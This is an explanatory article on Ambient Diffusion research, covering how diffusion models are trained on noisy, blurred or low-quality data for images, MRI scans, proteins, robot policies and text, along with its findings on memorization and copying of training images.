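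They first had the models generate brain images from scratch. A simple alternative is to reconstruct each training scan with a conventional algorithm and train an ordinary diffusion model on the results. This alternative had a better FID than the ambient model at R = 2 (18.6 against 30.3) and at R = 4, but a far worse one at R = 8 (103 against 48.2). A model trained on complete scans scored 10.4. Each score was computed from only 100 generated images, so small differences mean little.

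Aali and colleagues reconstructed a new patient's scan with a modified version of DPS, which, like the 2021 method, pulls the image toward the measurements at each step. They replaced the ordinary denoiser with the ambient one, which works from a partial image. The new measurements can be damaged in a different way from the training data.

At R = 2 and R = 4, DPS with a model trained on complete scans gave better reconstructions than the ambient model. At higher acceleration the ambient model did better, and at R = 8 the model trained on complete scans produced obvious artifacts. Aali and colleagues found the same pattern when they reconstructed images of animal faces from random linear measurements. The model trained on clean data did better only with more than about 1,000 measurements, for images made up of 12,288 numbers. The ambient models also needed fewer steps to reach a given quality.

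Aali and colleagues know of no theory that explains the crossover. Deleting data cannot add information, and the 2021 MRI paper proved that sampling from the correct posterior is close to the best any method can do. A likely cause is therefore DPS, which only approximates posterior sampling. It compares the measurements with the denoiser's single average image instead of the many clean images that are still possible, and those images differ greatly when there are few measurements. If so, ambient models are less affected by a crude sampler, and a more accurate sampler might restore the advantage of clean data.

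### Memorization and copyright

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images, so training on damaged images may also be useful to developers who have clean ones. UT Austin's *Artificial Intelligence Trained to Draw Inspiration From Images, Not Copy Them* (2024) presented Ambient Diffusion as a response to this problem, while artists were suing the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion over images that allegedly replicated their work.

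In the main test, Daras and colleagues fine-tuned DeepFloyd IF, an open image generator, on 3,000 clean celebrity portraits, and it often produced near copies of them. They then deleted 80% of the portraits' pixels and fine-tuned it again with their method. They generated 10,000 faces with each model and used DINOv2, a network that converts images into lists of features, to measure how similar each face was to the closest training image. The similarities were clearly lower for the second model, and the researchers never saw it produce a near copy. The university's release gives the masking as "up to 90%" and says the images remained high quality, while the paper reports some loss of quality. When trained on only 300 damaged portraits, the model did not memorize them, but the faces it generated were very poor.

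"Our framework allows for controlling the trade-off between memorization and performance," Daras said in UT Austin's release. Developers choose how much of each training image to delete. Deleting more reduces copying but makes the generated images worse.

Daras and colleagues write that they "cannot make any strict privacy claim" without assumptions about the data, and they strongly discourage using the method where privacy matters. Daras's earlier work also gives reason for caution, because Intermediate Layer Optimization had produced recognizable likenesses from 1% of a portrait's pixels, far less than the 20% kept in these training portraits.

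In the 2024 paper, Daras and colleagues tested SDXL itself for memorization. They took 10,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, masked whole faces or large objects, and had SDXL fill the gaps. Some results matched the originals almost pixel for pixel. In a second version of the test, they covered the images in heavy noise instead. This version worked without captions and found many more near copies than the usual method of generating pictures and searching for matches. SDXL's developers have not disclosed its training data, so the matches are strong evidence of memorization but not proof. The test starts from a damaged copy of the original, so it measures what someone who already has part of an image can extract. Ordinary users would see copies less often.

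In the same test, SDXL fine-tuned on noisy portraits reproduced its training images less closely than SDXL fine-tuned on clean ones. But Daras and colleagues point out that a training set may contain copyrighted images so corrupted that nobody could find them by inspection.

Shah and colleagues asked whether developers have to accept worse images to reduce memorization. High noise levels determine a picture's composition, and low levels determine its fine detail. They therefore trained on clean images at low noise and used the noisy-target loss at high noise, with a single noisy copy of each image. They made the copies before training began, because a network given a fresh copy in every round could average out the noise and recover the original.

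Their theoretical argument adapts work by Vitaly Feldman on classification. Suppose images belong to many kinds, some of them so rare that the training set has a single example. For a model trained at one fixed noise level, they proved that

error ≥ (error on unseen images) + τ₁·(error on one-of-a-kind training images)

τ₁ = E[w²(1 − w)^(n−1)] / E[w(1 − w)^(n−1)]

Here n is the number of training images and w is the frequency of a kind of image, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in training. For example, 200 of 1,000 training images might each be the only one of their kind, and each of those kinds might make up one in 1,000 images in the world. A model that does badly on all 200 would then do badly on a fifth of new images, so it has to fit them closely. But once noise has blurred cats and dogs together, the rare kinds merge into larger ones with many examples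 each, and a model loses little by not memorizing any single image.

The theorem shows where memorization helps but does not prove that the new method avoids it, and Shah and colleagues say that a full analysis is still missing. Their evidence for the method comes from experiments on small datasets. With 300 CIFAR-10 images, the share of generated pictures that counted as exact copies fell from 57% to 10%, and FID improved slightly, from 25.1 to 23.9. With 300 portraits, the share fell less, from 48% to 30%. With 3,000 portraits, ordinary training produced under 0.5% copies, and the new method made almost no difference.

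Training only on noisy portraits reduced copying further, to 11% with 300 images, but raised FID from the mixed method's 15.1 to 27.9. The mixed method produces sharper pictures because it copies detail from clean training images, so a developer who has no clean images, or isn't allowed to use them, can't use it.

It also does little by itself for models that generate images from captions, where a particular prompt can trigger a memorized image regardless of the starting noise. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, their method lowered the average similarity to the nearest training image only from 0.378 to 0.373. An existing technique that targets the captions lowered it to 0.208, and the two together lowered it to 0.192.

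## Research at MIT: using bad data of unknown kinds

Developers who lack a large clean dataset can often get a small one. Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How much is a noisy image worth?*, measured how much a few clean images help. They trained more than 80 models from scratch on datasets of 30,000 to 1.3 million images, varying the share of clean images and the amount of noise in the rest.

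In their method, a clean image contributes to training at every noise level, as in an ordinary diffusion model, while a noisy image contributes only at levels above its own, through the noisy-target loss. Below that level the denoiser learns from the clean images alone, so the method doesn't need the slow consistency loss.

The table gives the FID for images with noise of level 0.2.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
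|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, all clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| Full dataset, all noisy | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| Only a tenth of the dataset, clean | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| Full dataset, 10% clean and 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

Training on the mixture works nearly as well as training on a fully clean dataset, though training on any one part of it alone gives poor results. On CIFAR-10, a mixture with only 1% clean images achieved an FID of 3.53.

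Noise hides fine detail first, so a model can still learn composition from the noisy images and needs the clean ones only for texture. Daras and colleagues acknowledge that FID is not very sensitive to texture, so the scores may make the mixture look better than it is.

They found the same pattern in a simplified problem, where the task is to locate k cluster centers from noisy points. Compared with a point at noise level 1, a point at a higher level σ is 1/σ⁴ as useful for finding the low-dimensional space that contains the centers, but only 1/σ^(4k−2) as useful for locating the centers within that space. With three centers and a noise level of 2, these values are 1/16 and 1/1,024.

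With real images, it took far fewer noisy samples to replace a clean one. By comparing their models' scores, Daras and colleagues estimated that 1.5 to 1.75 images at noise level 0.2 can replace one clean image, as long as at least 10% of the dataset is clean. At that rate, the mixed ImageNet dataset is equivalent to 61% to 70% of a clean one. This fits the FID scores, which were 1.68 for the model trained on the mixed dataset and 1.65 for a model trained on a clean 70% of ImageNet.

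### Images with unknown faults

All of this work requires images whose only flaw is random noise at a known level. Pictures from the web may be blurred, compressed or badly lit, and nobody has recorded how. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras and colleagues add enough random noise to a bad image to hide its original flaw, then treat it as a good image with a known amount of noise.

To find the right amount of noise, developers need a set of good images and a set of bad ones. They add noise at many levels to both and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a noisy image came from the good set. At low noise, the classifier gives bad images a probability near 0. As the noise increases, the probability rises toward 0.5, which is no better than a guess. The developers choose a threshold just below 0.5 and find the lowest noise level at which the classifier's estimate passes it. In an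 example with slightly blurred images and a threshold of 0.45, that level was 1.64. The developers then add this much noise to the bad images and train on them only at higher noise levels, with the noisy-target loss. They can use one level for the whole bad set, but a separate level for each image worked better.

The method suits blur because natural images have most of their energy in broad shapes, while random noise is equally strong at every scale. Moderate noise therefore hides the fine detail, which is all that blur damages. A color shift, fog or a mask over part of the picture also changes the broad shapes, so hiding it takes much more noise. In the worst case, the noise destroys the whole image, and using the image is no better than discarding it.

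Some difference between good and bad images remains at any noise level, so training on bad ones always introduces some bias. In return, it reduces variance, the error that comes from having few examples. Daras and colleagues proved that noise limits the bias:

d_TV(P_σ, Q_σ) ≤ d_TV(P, Q)·D/(2σ)

P and Q are the distributions of good and bad images, and P_σ and Q_σ are the same distributions after adding noise of level σ. D is the largest possible distance between two images. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose one source produces only dark pixels (−1) and another only bright ones (+1). Their d_TV is 1 and D is 2, so at noise level 5 the bound is 0.2, while the true d_TV is 0.16.

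When bad images greatly outnumber good ones, there is a noise level above which including them reduces variance more than it increases bias. But the argument compares only upper bounds on the errors, and Daras and colleagues have not yet proved matching lower bounds.

The bound is also very loose for real images. If pixel values run from −1 to +1, two color images of 32 by 32 pixels can be 111 apart, so for distributions that do not overlap, the bound is uninformative below a noise level of about 55. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, the classifier chose average noise levels of 1.4 to 2.8. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper that Daras co-authored, proved a stronger bound for a simplified case. If two bell-curve distributions agree in their broad features and have little energy in fine detail, the bound falls with the square of the noise level and does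 not depend on how far apart they were initially.

Bad images can also be useful at low noise. A denoiser needs only a small patch around a pixel to remove slight noise from it, and patches from very different pictures can look alike. Developers train another classifier on patches and find the largest size at which it cannot tell the two sets apart. They then use the extra images at noise levels low enough for patches of that size to be enough. Many images are therefore useful at high and low noise but not in between, which Daras and colleagues call the "donut paradox".

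They tested patches by training a dog generator on a tenth of a set of dog pictures. Adding cat pictures at low noise lowered its FID from 12.08 to 8.92. Even adding abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs instead lowered it to 10.98. A cat generator that was better to begin with gained less from added pictures of wild animals, going from 5.20 to 4.89.

To test training on bad images at high noise levels, Daras and his colleagues heavily blurred 90% of the images in CIFAR-10. Their method reached an FID of 6.16, compared with 8.79 for training on only the clean 10% and 45.32 for treating every image as good.

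ImageNet has no labels for good and bad images, so Daras and colleagues ranked its images with an automatic quality score and took the top 10% as good. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, using both bad images and patches. With guidance, a standard technique that makes the requested category influence the image more strongly, the model's FID against unseen test images was 2.53, compared with 2.73 for the previous best model. Against the training images, the two models were almost equal, at 1.80 and 1.81. Daras and colleagues attribute this to reduced memorization, since copying training images improves the score only against those images.

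They also trained a model to generate images from captions. More than a quarter of its training pictures came from DiffusionDB, a collection of images made by an outdated diffusion model. When they used these pictures only above noise level 2, a value they picked without tuning, the FID fell from 12.37 to 10.61. The usual approach, training on everything and then fine-tuning on the best data, did slightly better, at 10.27, but the Omni model's images scored 13% higher on a measure of diversity.

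### Cleaning the dataset with its own model

A model trained this way can also improve its own training data. *Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, 2026) starts with an Omni model and its dataset, in which the bad images carry added noise. The model removes part of that noise by posterior sampling, for instance lowering the level from 2 to 1. The partly cleaned images can be used for training at more noise levels, so the model is trained further on them. The next loop returns to the original noisy images, and the improved model cleans them more thoroughly.

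One loop lowered the FID in all six tests on blurred or compressed CIFAR-10 images, by up to 17%. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, so longer training does not explain the difference. On the captioned images, one loop lowered the FID from 10.61 to 10.06.

Processing a dataset cannot add information about the world, as Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues acknowledge. But they argue that cleaning can still help because training is imperfect and the first model may not extract everything the data contain. Cleaning rearranges the same information so that the next round of training can use more of it. They proved that it moves the bad images closer to the good ones if the model's errors are small enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether the errors are small enough in a particular case.

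Another objection is that models trained on their own output tend to deteriorate, because each generation learns the previous one's mistakes. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues reduce this risk by stopping the cleaning early and treating the results as still noisy. The remaining noise hides some of the model's mistakes, and the noisy-target loss accounts for that noise. They also limit the number of loops. The table shows the FID for blurred CIFAR-10 images.

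| Share of the noise level removed in each loop | Start | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.67 | 5.17 | 5.31 | 5.22 | 4.96 |
| Three quarters | 5.67 | 5.14 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 5.08 |
| All | 5.67 | 5.03 | 4.99 | 5.86 | 8.93 |

Removing all the noise each time left the model much worse after four loops than at the start. Removing three quarters of it worked best, but only for three loops. The precautions therefore delay the deterioration but don't prevent it, and developers have to find the stopping point by trial and error.

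The cleaning also takes a lot of computing power. For the captioned images, it took a day on 48 processors, while the training that followed took about seven hours on eight, so cleaning used about 20 times as much computation. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues recommend the method only when data are scarcer than computing power, and advise using fresh data instead where possible.

### Alternating between reconstruction and training

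Dataloops resembles expectation maximization, an older statistical method for incomplete data that fills in the missing parts with the current model, fits a new model to the result, and repeats. In *DiffEM*, Danial Hosseintabar, Fan Chen, Daras and colleagues applied expectation maximization to diffusion models. Unlike Dataloops, their method requires exact knowledge of how the damage arose and reconstructs each image completely in every round.

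Its closest competing method is EM-MMPS, which François Rozet and colleagues published in 2024. EM-MMPS trains an ordinary image generator and needs an approximation to make its output fit the damaged image. The approximation treats the clean images that could have produced the damaged one as a single bell curve, which can be badly wrong when they fall into several groups. Hosseintabar and colleagues avoid this approximation by training a network that takes the damaged image as an input and generates reconstructions directly. They make the network's training pairs by applying the known kind of damage to the previous round's reconstructions.

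On CIFAR-10 with 75% of the pixels missing, a generator trained on DiffEM's reconstructions had an FID of 10.24, compared with 13.18 for EM-MMPS. Ambient Diffusion did far worse than either, even with only 60% missing. DiffEM also needed 21 rounds instead of EM-MMPS's 32, and each round took less time.

The results on celebrity faces are less clear. With 75% of the pixels missing, DiffEM's generator had a far better FID than EM-MMPS's, 10.75 against 61.40. But when Hosseintabar and colleagues computed the same kind of distance with DINOv2 features, EM-MMPS did better, 322 against 424. DiffEM's reconstructions of the damaged faces were better on both measures.

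*DiffEM* includes a proof that, apart from errors in training, the model's fit to the damaged data never gets worse from one round to the next. A good fit does not guarantee the right clean images, because different clean distributions can produce the same damaged data.

### Proteins, robots and text

Daras and his co-authors have often said that these methods should matter most in science, and their main scientific test so far is on proteins. Generative models can propose the shapes of new proteins, which may lead to new drugs, vaccines or enzymes. Experiments have determined relatively few protein structures, so developers also train the models on predictions from AlphaFold, a program that computes a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold's predictions are worse for longer, more complex proteins, and developers usually discard the predictions that are doubtful.

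In *Ambient Proteins* (2025), Daras, Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues kept many of them. In place of Omni's classifier, they used the confidence score from 0 to 100 that AlphaFold gives each prediction. According to Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues, structures that score at least 90 contribute at all 1,000 noise levels, those from 80 to 90 only from level 600 up, and those from 70 to 80 only from level 900 up.

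The usual measures of success are designability and diversity. To measure designability, researchers have one program propose amino acid sequences for a generated shape and another predict how each sequence would fold. The shape counts as designable if at least one prediction closely matches it. Diversity is the number of distinct groups among the designable shapes, divided by the number of such shapes. For proteins of 700 amino acids, Daras and colleagues raised designability from the previous best model's 70% to 88%, and diversity from 45% to 85%. Their model had 17 million parameters and the earlier one had 200 million, according to their project website.

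Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues then ran one Dataloop on shorter proteins and added three points to the confidence score of each cleaned structure. Diversity rose by 14.3%, from 0.615 to 0.703, and designability fell by 0.2 percentage points to 99.0%. Both measures depend on other neural networks' predictions, and nobody has yet made these proteins in a laboratory to check them.

Good robot demonstrations are hard to collect because skilled people must steer the robot, while clumsy or irrelevant ones are plentiful. Wei and colleagues trained diffusion models that generate a robot's next movements. These models set the overall plan at high noise levels and the fine motions at low ones. A clumsy demonstration of the right task can therefore help at high noise, and a skilled demonstration of the wrong task can help at low noise. The extra data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 2.4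 million robot recordings of mixed quality. On two real-world tasks, their method performed up to 33% better than the usual practice of mixing in all the data at every noise level.

Text required a different rule. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues, 2026), an October paper with Daras as last author, studied models that generate text by filling in hidden words. In these models, "noise" means hiding words, which does not make two kinds of text alike. For example, a single visible technical term can show that a passage is about medicine. Mixing in other texts at high noise would therefore teach the model to start writing on the wrong subject.

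At low noise, enough words are visible to settle the subject, and texts on other subjects can still teach grammar and spelling. Kleutgens and colleagues therefore use related texts only below a cutoff, at noise levels where a classifier can still tell the two kinds apart. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* requires the opposite, since there the classifier must fail. For an ideal model, and assuming that no text belongs to both kinds, they proved that

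probability of generating the wrong kind of text = λ/(1 − λ)·C

where λ is the share of related texts in training below the cutoff. C is the average probability that the classifier gives to the wanted kind when it receives a related text at the cutoff. If λ is one half and C is 0.01, one generated text in a hundred will be of the wrong kind.

The method also works on proteins written as sequences of amino acids. Kleutgens and colleagues adapted an existing model to a protein family with only 197 known examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method nearly doubled the share of generated sequences that were new, foldable and members of the family.
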